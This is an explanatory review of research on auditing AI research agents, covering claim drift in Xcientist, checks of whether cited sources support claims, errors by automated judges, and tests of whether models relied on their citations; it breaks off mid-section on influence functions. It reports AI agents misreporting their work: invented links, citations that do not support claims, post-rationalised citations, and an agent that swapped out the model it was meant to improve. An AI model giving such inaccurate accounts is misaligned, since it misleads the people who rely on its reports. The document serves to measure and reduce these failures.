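*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Xcientist, a research agent that aims to keep its claims consistent with its evidence as a project changes. It starts from an "evidence graph" built from about 50,000 computer science papers. The graph records each paper's methods, their limitations, the data used to test them and the older methods they were compared with. A typical entry has separate fields for a quotation from the paper, a summary and an interpretation, so a reader can distinguish the paper's content from the system's reading of it. Xcientist uses these entries to choose an idea and then to plan the experiments that test it.

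It also draws up a "validation contract" for each stage of the experimental work. The contract specifies the inputs, the files the agent may change, the required outputs and the conditions for finishing. One agent does the work and another checks the output against the contract. Work that fails goes back for repair. An agent cannot pass a stage just by writing that it has finished, because the contract requires files and results. If an idea has several components, the contract also requires an ablation for each one.

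A traffic forecasting project illustrates the problem that the contracts address. The plan was to improve an existing model, Graph WaveNet, by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version forecast traffic less accurately, but it had replaced Graph WaveNet, so the experiment did not test whether corrections would help. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet. In an ablation, removing one filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, so Xcientist replaced the filter with another component. The final version reduced the average error from 1.588 to 1.556.

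Even with good records, the evidence was sometimes incomplete. In a second project, Xcientist designed a memory system for language models. The memory system answered questions better than an earlier one while using 64% less text, but some components had no completed ablation. Wang and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to the whole system rather than to specific components.

They define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the source, code or experiment credited with supporting it. They look for it in three places:

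- **From evidence to idea.** The cited sources must have found what the system credits them with, under the conditions it describes.
- **From idea to implementation.** The method credited with a result must be the method that ran.
- **From experiment to claim.** The completed experiments must justify the wording of the claim, including its scope and certainty.

Changing the plan does not count as drift if the system updates its claims to match. In the traffic project, replacing Graph WaveNet would have counted as drift if the final paper had described the replacement as an added correction.

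An auditor who examines a claim can find that it has support, find a mismatch, or lack the records to decide. Wang and colleagues combine the last two outcomes in a claim drift rate:

**claim drift rate = (D + U) / N**

Here D is the number of claims with a confirmed mismatch, U is the number that the auditor could not verify, and N is the number of claims examined. In the memory project, Xcientist made 43 claims that relied on earlier research. One did not match its source and the auditor could not verify four others, so the rate was (1 + 4) / 43, or 11.6%.

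The name is misleading because a system can have a high rate with no known cases of drift. In the same project, the agent InternAgent-1.5 made 16 claims about what it had implemented. The audit found no mismatches but could not verify any of the claims, so the rate was 100%.

Wang and colleagues audited Xcientist and three other agents on three projects, the third of which concerned neural networks for solving equations in physics. With three projects and three places to look for drift, they made nine comparisons, and Xcientist had the lowest rate in all of them. Its rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%. Adding up the counts gives a clearer picture of where its advantage lies:

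| System | Claims examined | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

A claim appears more than once in these totals if the auditors checked it for more than one kind of drift.

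Most of Xcientist's advantage comes from having fewer unverifiable claims. Its overall drift rate is 8.0%, compared with 51.4% for EvoScientist, but the two have almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches. The gap between Xcientist and AI Scientist v2 is about 40 percentage points, and unverifiable claims account for about 35 of them. The first audit therefore shows mainly that Xcientist's claims were easier to check. This helps readers, but it does not mean the other systems' claims had worse support.

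The last column of the table is stronger evidence of a difference in support. Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-6 Astra, with web access, reassess all 198 cases that the first audit could not verify. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and left 28 unresolved. Only one of the new mismatches was Xcientist's. Adding these to the mismatches from the first audit gives mismatch rates of 1.1% for Xcientist and between 8.1% and 18.9% for the other three agents. Most of the unverified claims therefore did have support, but missing records had also kept the first audit from finding the new errors.

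These figures depend on a language model's verdicts and should be treated with some caution. In a small human review of 20 selected cases, the reviewers agreed with the automated label in 14 and changed the other six to "supported". Five of the six had been labelled unverifiable, but the reviewers found further records, such as the results of a completed run. The sixth had been labelled a confirmed mismatch, which the reviewers rejected after clarifying what the claim said about its source. The automated audits may therefore have been too harsh, though 20 cases are too few to show by how much, or whether this affected some systems more than others. The wider search also left out the claims that the first audit had marked as supported, so any mistakes among those remain in the figures.

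The auditors examined each agent's own claims, so the claims differed between systems, and Xcientist had about three times as many as any other. An agent that makes many modest statements about its own files will do better on this measure than an equally careful agent that makes a few ambitious ones. Wang and colleagues also decided which records an auditor would need, and they had designed Xcientist to keep records of that kind.

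Wang and colleagues say the comparison also cannot separate the effects of Xcientist's evidence graph, its contracts and its division of ideas into components. They suggest running the system repeatedly with and without each part, and giving the auditors comparable access to evidence each time. A similar experiment could compare the papers ScientistOne produces with and without its tags and verifier, using the same language model, search tools and tasks.

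## How is it checked that a cited source supports a claim?

To check whether cited sources support a text, a person or program splits the text into claims, finds each cited source, fetches the relevant passage, and judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it. The audit of ScientistOne and its rivals looked up the papers those systems cited, but did not measure how often the papers supported the text.

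How the text is split affects the result, because a citation at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that applies such a citation to every earlier sentence in the passage that has none of its own. Language models do often use one citation to cover several preceding sentences, but the rule will sometimes count a source as failing to support a sentence it wasn't cited for.

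### Finding the source

A program can test a web link by requesting the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents. When a page failed to load, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to load, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy. For four OpenAI models, none of the failed links had a copy, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of finding them in a search. The archive does not hold every page, so the links counted as invented probably include some to real pages that have gone offline, although Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds.

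Most of those ten models are now old, and the problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that runs the same test, so they could replace bad links before answering. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites block automated requests, but most of those sampled opened in an ordinary browser.

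A citation can lead to a real paper that is the wrong one. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave research agents unsolved biomedical questions and checked the 4,863 citations in their answers. Of these, 0.7% led nowhere, and an LLM judge found that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. One answer said that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective but gave the catalogue number of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly correct and the answer named the right trial, so a reader who already knew the subject would have little reason to follow the link.

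The format of a reference also affects how much an existence check can show. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for citations in seven formats. They used Med-V1, a small language model they had trained to judge support, to compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. When the models cited papers by their numbers in PubMed, a catalogue of biomedical research, every number led to a real paper, but 96% of GPT-4o's papers and 86% of GPT-5's did not support the claim. Only 45% to 83% of conventional references, which give details such as the title and journal, led to a paper, but about half of those papers supported the claim. A made-up PubMed number, unlike a made-up title, will usually match a real paper because PubMed numbers its records in order.

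### Judging support

Researchers often treat support as entailment. A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage, and knows nothing else about the subject, would conclude that the claim is true. The genetic study supports the claim that protein Q raises the risk of heart failure, and a study in which the gene variants made no difference would contradict it. A study that found more protein Q in sicker patients would neither support nor contradict the claim, although a similarity search could rank it just as high.

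SciFact is an early dataset whose approach shaped later work on checking scientific claims against sources. It pairs expert-written claims with research abstracts and marks the sentences that support or contradict each claim. Researchers first used it to train specialised programs, and now often use it to test how well general language models judge whether a source supports a claim.

These three verdicts don't settle every case in real reports, so a judge needs further rules. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to count a source that supports only one component of a claim as partial support. Several sources may support a claim together, but the judge must not fill in a missing premise. Neither a result obtained under different conditions nor a source that the checker failed to obtain counts as contradicting the claim. The judge also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports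 the claim and whether any available source does, so if a claim about protein Q is true but cites the wrong paper, the citation still fails.

An LLM judge usually applies such rules. Med-V1 is a judge designed to be cheap enough to use on millions of citations. It has three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is few by current standards. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million claims paired with abstracts, and it scores each pair from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). On five datasets labelled by people, its verdict matched the label about 73% of the time, much the same as GPT-5 and other large models. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the mismatches and found that in 139 of them the model's verdict was also acceptable or the claim was badly written.

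### Citation recall and citation precision

Two percentages summarise the verdicts on a whole answer:

**citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / all claims**

**citation precision = citations that contribute to support / all citations**

The checker considers all the sources cited for a claim together to measure recall, and each citation separately to measure precision. *Wyvern* (2026) counts a citation toward precision if the sources together support the claim and either the cited source would be enough alone or the other sources would not be enough without it.

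Suppose an agent writes five sentences about protein Q and cites four papers. Paper A is the genetic study, B is a study of patients with heart failure, C is a laboratory study of heart muscle, and D is a study of the kidneys.

| Sentence | Cited papers | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People born with variants that increase protein Q develop heart failure more often. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
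| 2. Among patients with heart failure, the sicker ones have more protein Q. | B, C | Yes, but only because of B | 1 of 2 |
| 3. Strained heart muscle releases protein Q, and the kidneys remove it from the blood. | C, D | Yes, each supports one half | 2 of 2 |
| 4. Drugs that lower protein Q prevent heart failure. | A | No, A tested no drugs | 0 of 1 |
| 5. One adult in five has a high level of protein Q. | None | No | None to count |

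The sources support three of the five sentences, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Recall falls when an agent leaves out citations it needs, and precision falls when it adds citations that don't help support a claim.

Both scores depend on how the checker divides the text, so they can change even when the agent's answer does not. If the checker splits sentence 3 into two claims and assigns both papers to each, four of six claims have support, and recall rises to 67%. Only four of what are now eight citations count, so precision falls to 50%.

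Other studies use similar names for different measures. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines "citation accuracy" as the share of citations whose source supports the statement on its own. If sentence 3 is not split, neither C nor D passes this test, and the accuracy of the protein Q answer is 2/6, or 33%. *DeepTRACE* calculates "citation thoroughness" by counting every case in which a listed source supports a statement, then taking the share of those cases that the answer cites. In the paper's worked example, the answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten cases of support, so its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10.

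### How often AI systems' citations hold up

According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, to automate this process for medicine. They used it to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, though just over half of its answers were fully supported. The unsupported statements were probably clustered in certain answers. If they had occurred independently, only about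 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by four of SourceCheckup's developers about an earlier version, describes some of the mistakes. One model response recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. Another response included the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source concluded that the evidence did not support this. To test GPT-4, the automated judge, doctors reviewed hundreds of pairs of claims and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

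In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested "deep research" tools, which search the web at length and write long reports. They used 303 questions, some on controversial topics and some from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Citation accuracy was 79% for GPT-5's deep research tool, 72% for YouChat's, 62% for Copilot's and 58% for Perplexity's. For Gemini's, they report 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text. They also report that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. This is hard to reconcile with its 58% citation accuracy, unless most of its accurate citations were attached to statements they classed as irrelevant to the question.

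More recent systems are better at finding relevant pages than at reporting what is on them. In 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on web research. GPT-5.4's links always worked, and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts only 48% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on this last measure, at 77%, and the lowest score among the commercial models was 39%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date.

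When Onweller and colleagues let models search longer by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine, in which case a long reference list doesn't show that a report is reliable.

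Two studies from the autumn of 2026 found very different levels of support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google displays in response to medical searches. The cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. *MagTrace* (2026) tested how well language models identify the magnetic order of materials, or how the magnetism of their atoms lines up. When the model answered from memory, 17% of the cited abstracts that *MagTrace* could check contradicted the claim, compared with 5% when it ran a single search and 7% for a full research agent. Most of the abstracts cited after a search supported the claim. A narrow scientific question with a short answer is probably easier to cite correctly than general health advice.

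### How often people's citations hold up

People also cite papers that don't support their claims. In medicine, researchers have measured this since the 1980s by comparing published sentences with their sources. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of citations contained an error. The estimate for major errors, where the source does not agree with the claim at all, was 11.9%. A typical minor error in one early study was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

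*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) updated the estimate using 46 studies and about 32,000 citations, and found a total error rate of 16.9%, with major errors at 8.0%. The rate fell because of a change in calculation, not because authors have become more careful. Many older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, which inflated the rate because authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the original 28 studies, the total was 17.0%. A separate recalculation in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* gave 14.5% for original research articles.

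Jeong's agents are the closest comparison to human authors because they also worked on medical questions, and citing a wrong paper, as they sometimes did, is similar to a major error. Their rate of wrong papers was 15.9%, or 10.6% with a different LLM judge, compared with a major error rate of 8.0% for people. The agents seem to make serious errors somewhat more often than people, but results vary so widely between studies of human papers that neither of the agents' figures would be unusual among them. The AI Overviews and most of the models that Onweller and colleagues tested appear to do far worse than human authors, but those studies covered web pages, used automated judges and often counted partial support as failure.

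Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to check about 57,000 cited statements in human-written clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 2,700 as contradicting their sources. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. One guideline said that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial found no lasting benefit. If the sample is typical, roughly 900 of the statements, or 1.5%, contradict their sources. The total number of citation errors could be higher, because Med-V1 found neither support nor contradiction for another 41% of the statements and nobody checked how many of those were errors. Such a tool can help experts decide where to look, but they still need to review what it flags, since the annotators confirmed only about a third of their sample.

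### Errors by the judge

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI-written answers to five automated judges. The share of citations that a judge called unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. The judges largely agreed on which citations were good but not on which were bad. A laboratory that removed every flagged citation would therefore remove different ones depending on which judge it used.

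Goo and colleagues tested the judges on 208 SciFact pairs that people had already labelled. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of the good citations but rejected only 54% of the bad ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the bad ones but accepted only 25% of the good ones. In the AI-written answers, however, the strictest judge accepted at least 82% of the citations. It must have rejected good citations much less often there than on SciFact, so a judge's error rate on one set of texts doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another.

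Automated judges can also be too lenient. In *InsightRAG* (2026), people rechecked 24 of an automated judge's verdicts and disagreed with four, and in all four the judge had been more lenient than they were. People sometimes disagree with one another too. Jin and colleagues asked three annotators with biomedical training to score 100 pairs on the five-point scale, then resolve their differences by discussion. The annotators' original scores matched the agreed score for only 54, 57 and 69 of the pairs.

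Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect judge safely. Suppose a laboratory has 99 citations that people have labelled unsupported, and wants to catch at least 90% of such citations in future. The judge scores each of the 99 on how likely the source is to support the claim. The laboratory sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the 90th as its threshold, and has people review every new citation that scores at or below it. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of catching it is at least 90 in 100. This holds however bad the judge is, but a bad judge will also send many good citations for review. The guarantee requires new citations to resemble the labelled ones, so they advise laboratories to set the threshold using examples from their own field.

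### Finding the agent that made the mistake

In many deep research tools, several agents pass information along a chain. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. If a sentence in the report lacks support, its developer needs to know which agent to fix. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, find out by comparing each agent's output with the material that agent received. For each faulty sentence, they begin with the agent that wrote the final report, and an LLM judge runs these tests in order:

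1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside any of these passages that carry no citation. If the rest are not enough, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It compares the sentence's citations with those on the remaining passages. The agent may have left out all the citations or only some of the necessary ones.

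If the sentence passes every test, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the tests there, until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. Suppose the final report states that protein Q raises the risk of heart failure, and the researcher's notes state the same with the same citation. The orchestrator then introduced no error. But if the searcher's summary states only that patients have more protein Q, the researcher turned an association into a cause, and the method attributes the error to the researcher.

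Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to three open-source tools, which had citation recall of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. In the best of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Yet the method traced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report. Another may be that the method works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The verdicts matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

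The results suggested two simple repairs to AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes raised citation precision from 88% to 94%, and instructing it not to use information without a citation raised precision to 91%. Each change also raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, but with only 50 questions, that gain is little larger than the statistical uncertainty in each score.

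### What the checks miss

Many checkers, like ScientistOne's verifier, read only abstracts, because these are free and short. They miss limitations stated only in the body of a paper, and they may reject a sound claim because the relevant number appears only in one of the paper's tables.

Subscription journals cause a similar problem because a checker may be unable to read the cited article. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the links they collected and left them out of calculations that needed the text. *InsightRAG* counts a reference that it cannot verify as unsupported. A system that cites many subscription journals will therefore score much lower under *InsightRAG*'s rule, even if all its citations are sound.

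A citation can also pass every check and still mislead, because the checks don't show whether the system relied on the source or found it afterwards, or whether the source is a fair choice. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information, argues that readers also need to know whether a source is adequate for the purpose, given its age, its design and the people studied. An agent can score 100% for both recall and precision if it cites the favourable genetic study of protein Q but omits the two larger ones that disagree with it.

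## How can one tell whether a system relied on the source it cites?

A source can support a claim even if the system didn't rely on it. The language model may have learned the answer in training or taken it from another passage that it read but didn't cite. To find out whether the system relied on the cited source, someone has to change what the model reads or examine its internal calculations.

### Post-rationalisation

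The term comes from research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used it for a model that answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document to match. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that takes its answer from the first document will cite it. A model that answers from its training may cite the same document, or it may cite the one about nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

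Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations leave out the causal condition. This condition can hold even when the document doesn't support the statement, since a system that misreads a paper has still relied on it.

Some systems post-rationalise by design. They write the whole answer and then run a separate search for references, so the cited documents can't have affected the text. A system that reads passages first and adds citations as it writes may rely on the passages it cites, but nothing guarantees that it does.

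### Changing the source

The most direct test is to change the cited passage and run the system again:

1. Run the system several times with nothing changed, to see how much its answer varies by chance.
2. Remove the passage, replace it with an irrelevant one, or edit the finding in it.
3. Run the system again and check whether the claim is still there.

If an agent reads a copy of the genetic study edited to show no effect, and now writes that protein Q has no effect, it relied on the study. If it still writes that protein Q has an effect, it may have ignored the study all along, or it may normally rely on the study but have rejected the edited version because the edit conflicted with the other papers it read.

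It is also hard to interpret the result when a claim survives the removal of the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues point out that once a document is removed, a model may draw on other evidence or its memory, even if it used the document the first time. If the claim still appears after every passage that states the finding is removed, the model could have written it from memory originally, but this doesn't prove that it did.

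Changing a small, arbitrary detail makes a clearer test. If someone changes the number of people in the study from 48,200 to 48,900 and the report gives 48,900, the number must have come from the edited paper. But this shows that the system relied on the paper only for that number, and the word "raise" could still have come from the training text.

Removing a sentence can also change a claim merely because it changes the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. Removing whole passages rather than single sentences makes this less likely.

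### Scoring every passage at once

ContextCite is a method for estimating how much each part of a model's input contributed to a statement. It doesn't ask the model to write a new answer. It takes the original statement and measures how probable the model finds it when parts of the input are missing:

1. Divide the input into sources, which may be passages or single sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of sources, keeping each with a probability of one half, and delete the rest.
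3. Record the probability p that the model would write the original statement from what remains.
4. Convert p to log-odds, **ln(p / (1 − p))**. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no limits, so they are easier to model as a sum.
5. Repeat with other subsets, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets many of the small ones to exactly zero.
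6. Read off each source's weight as its score.

The fitted equation is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the much more complicated language model.

Suppose the agent writes that protein Q raises the risk of heart failure after reading four passages: A is the genetic study, B the study of patients, C the laboratory study of heart muscle and D the kidney study. These invented results come from six subsets:

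| Passages kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 95% | 3 |
| A, B | 95% | 3 |
| A, C | 88% | 2 |
| B, C, D | 27% | −1 |
| B | 27% | −1 |
| C, D | 12% | −2 |

Before any penalty, the equation that fits them is:

**log-odds = −2 + 4A + 1B + 0C + 0D**

Each letter equals 1 if its passage is present and 0 if it is missing. Passage A has by far the largest weight, so a citation to A would be faithful. Passage B makes a small difference, and C and D make none. The −2 means that without any of the passages, the model would give the statement a probability of 12%.

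If the model had learned about protein Q in training, the probability might be 95% even with no passages. The equation would then start with 3, and every weight would be close to zero. A citation to A would still pass a check for support, but it would be a post-rationalisation.

Redundant passages can also produce low scores. Suppose a review article, E, replaces the kidney study and repeats the finding of the genetic study. The log-odds now rise by 4 if A, E or both are present. Removing either A or E alone leaves the probability at 95%, so a test that removes one passage at a time would score both at zero, even though removing both cuts the probability to 27%.

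Random subsets handle this better because some of them leave out both passages. An ordinary linear fit to all 16 possible subsets gives:

**log-odds = −1 + 2A + 1B + 0C + 2E**

A and E now share the credit. But the equation predicts a probability of 50% when both are missing, and the true figure is 27%. If five passages repeated the finding, each would get a weight of only 0.25, which the LASSO penalty might reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have trouble in such cases. They suggest setting aside a few subsets and checking whether the equation predicts the results for those subsets.

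In one example, ContextCite needed to run the model on only 32 subsets of the input's 98 sentences. The number of runs required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In tests on question answering and news summaries, removing the sentences that ContextCite scored highest generally lowered the probability of the model generating the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by simpler methods. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the input as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to do one-at-a-time removal with less computation, including using a smaller model as a stand-in, but the smaller the stand-in, the less its scores match those of the original model.

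ContextCite can miss sources when one statement follows from another. Suppose a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method measures the probability of the second sentence given the first, so deleting the document that gives the birth year may not change that probability. A scientific report contains many such sentences, since its conclusions usually follow from results it has already stated.

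### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding text to a document would lead a model to cite it. They gave questions and retrieved documents to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite sources. They then copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked again. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for the same statement 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. They did not measure how often the model would have cited those documents without the added phrase.

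Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with this control on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

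For each planted passage, they subtracted the citation rate without the planted words from the rate with them. The importance of this depends on where the words go:

- **A retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.** Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so it would give the original answer again. The control rate is therefore zero.
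- **A passage from an unrelated question.** The model might cite this passage even without the planted words, so the rate had to be measured. It was 17 in 7,625, or 0.2%.
- **A passage already cited for another sentence.** On one set of questions, the model cited 58 of 69 such passages somewhere in its answer after the planting. That looks like widespread post-rationalisation, but it had cited all 69 before the planting, because that was how Khan and Bhuyan chose them.

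They also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for good results, in this case mainly for correct final answers. The table shows how often a citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited before:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
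|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan say that about one in seven of the original model's citations on the Wikipedia-based questions was unfaithful. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate for all three sets together is 13%, or about one in eight. The rate for web pages is much lower, so no single figure describes the model.

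Training on correct answers did not make citations more faithful. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, and the only clear difference was that R-Search did three points worse on the web pages. This isn't surprising, since the rewards did not depend on whether a citation was right. But the agents were given five fixed passages and could not search as they had been trained to, so the result may not hold for their normal use. The comparison also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and extra training on search tasks.

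The moved citations are less clearly evidence of post-rationalisation. In the Batman case, the model may well have taken its answer from the article about Ledger both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. The planted words also make the cartoon summary look like a source for the answer, so a model told to cite the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second possibility and did not check the cases by hand. Their results show that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but not that one in seven ordinary citations is unfaithful.

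### Influential passages that the answer doesn't cite

A reader may also want to know about passages that affected the answer but aren't in the reference list. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that removes each retrieved passage in turn and gives it one of four labels:

| | Removing it changes the output a lot | Removing it changes the output less |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
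| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi give the example of a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model read ten passages, correctly answered that both men were American, and cited the two expected articles. ProvenAI labelled one cited passage "used", the other a "hallucinated citation", and seven of the remaining passages "uncited influential". Faizan and Alharthi suggest that articles about other American film-makers had reinforced the answer.

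The labels are useful, but this example is weak evidence for them. ProvenAI scores a passage's influence from 0 to 1 by how many words and citations change when the model answers again without it. The average for the ten passages was 0.97, so even the lowest score was at least about 0.65. Removing any of the passages, including the "hallucinated citation", therefore changed most of the output. A small model that rewords its answer whenever its input changes would produce the same pattern. The system also sets its threshold at the median score or higher, so the labels only rank passages against one another.

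Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions with the influence test switched off, because it would have required about 11 times as many model calls. The model's citations matched the expected articles much better than its answers matched the correct ones, with scores of 72% and 54%. Without the influence test, the study does not show how often cited and influential passages differ.

### Looking inside the model

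Another approach is to find the parts of a model that produce citations. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, using a technique called activation patching. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another to see which ones affect the result:

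1. Give the model a question with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and record all its activations. The model answers and adds a citation.
2. Give it the same question with an irrelevant document. It answers from memory and adds no citation.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one place with those from the first run.
4. Measure how far this moves the model towards adding a citation.

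The measure is the model's score for an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, minus its score for a full stop. Suppose this difference is 4 points with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If patching activations from the first run into the second raises the difference to 1, the patch has recovered (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)), or half, of the gap. Patching in the other direction shows which activations are necessary for the citation.

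No single component controlled citing. In an early layer, the model processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and this information later reached the same name in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contributed, and disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour. Later layers combined these signals. Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

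van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing depends heavily on matching names between the document and the question. The activations where the model produced its answer were not among the most important, which suggests that citing may be partly separate from answering. If so, a model could cite the right document without having used it.

However, the experiment was likely to make name matching look important. The irrelevant documents had the same structure as the relevant ones but were about other things, so one might state the capital of Norway. Matching names was therefore a sensible way to tell whether a document was relevant. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not map the components that produce the answer, so they could not show how far these overlap with the components that produce the citation.

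### Tracing an answer to training text

If an answer didn't come from the passages, it may be possible to find where in its training text the model learned it. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its developers retrained it without a particular example. Actually retraining the model once for every example would be far too expensive. The estimate uses gradients, which describe how small changes to each of the model's parameters would affect its error on a piece of text:

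**influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(example)**

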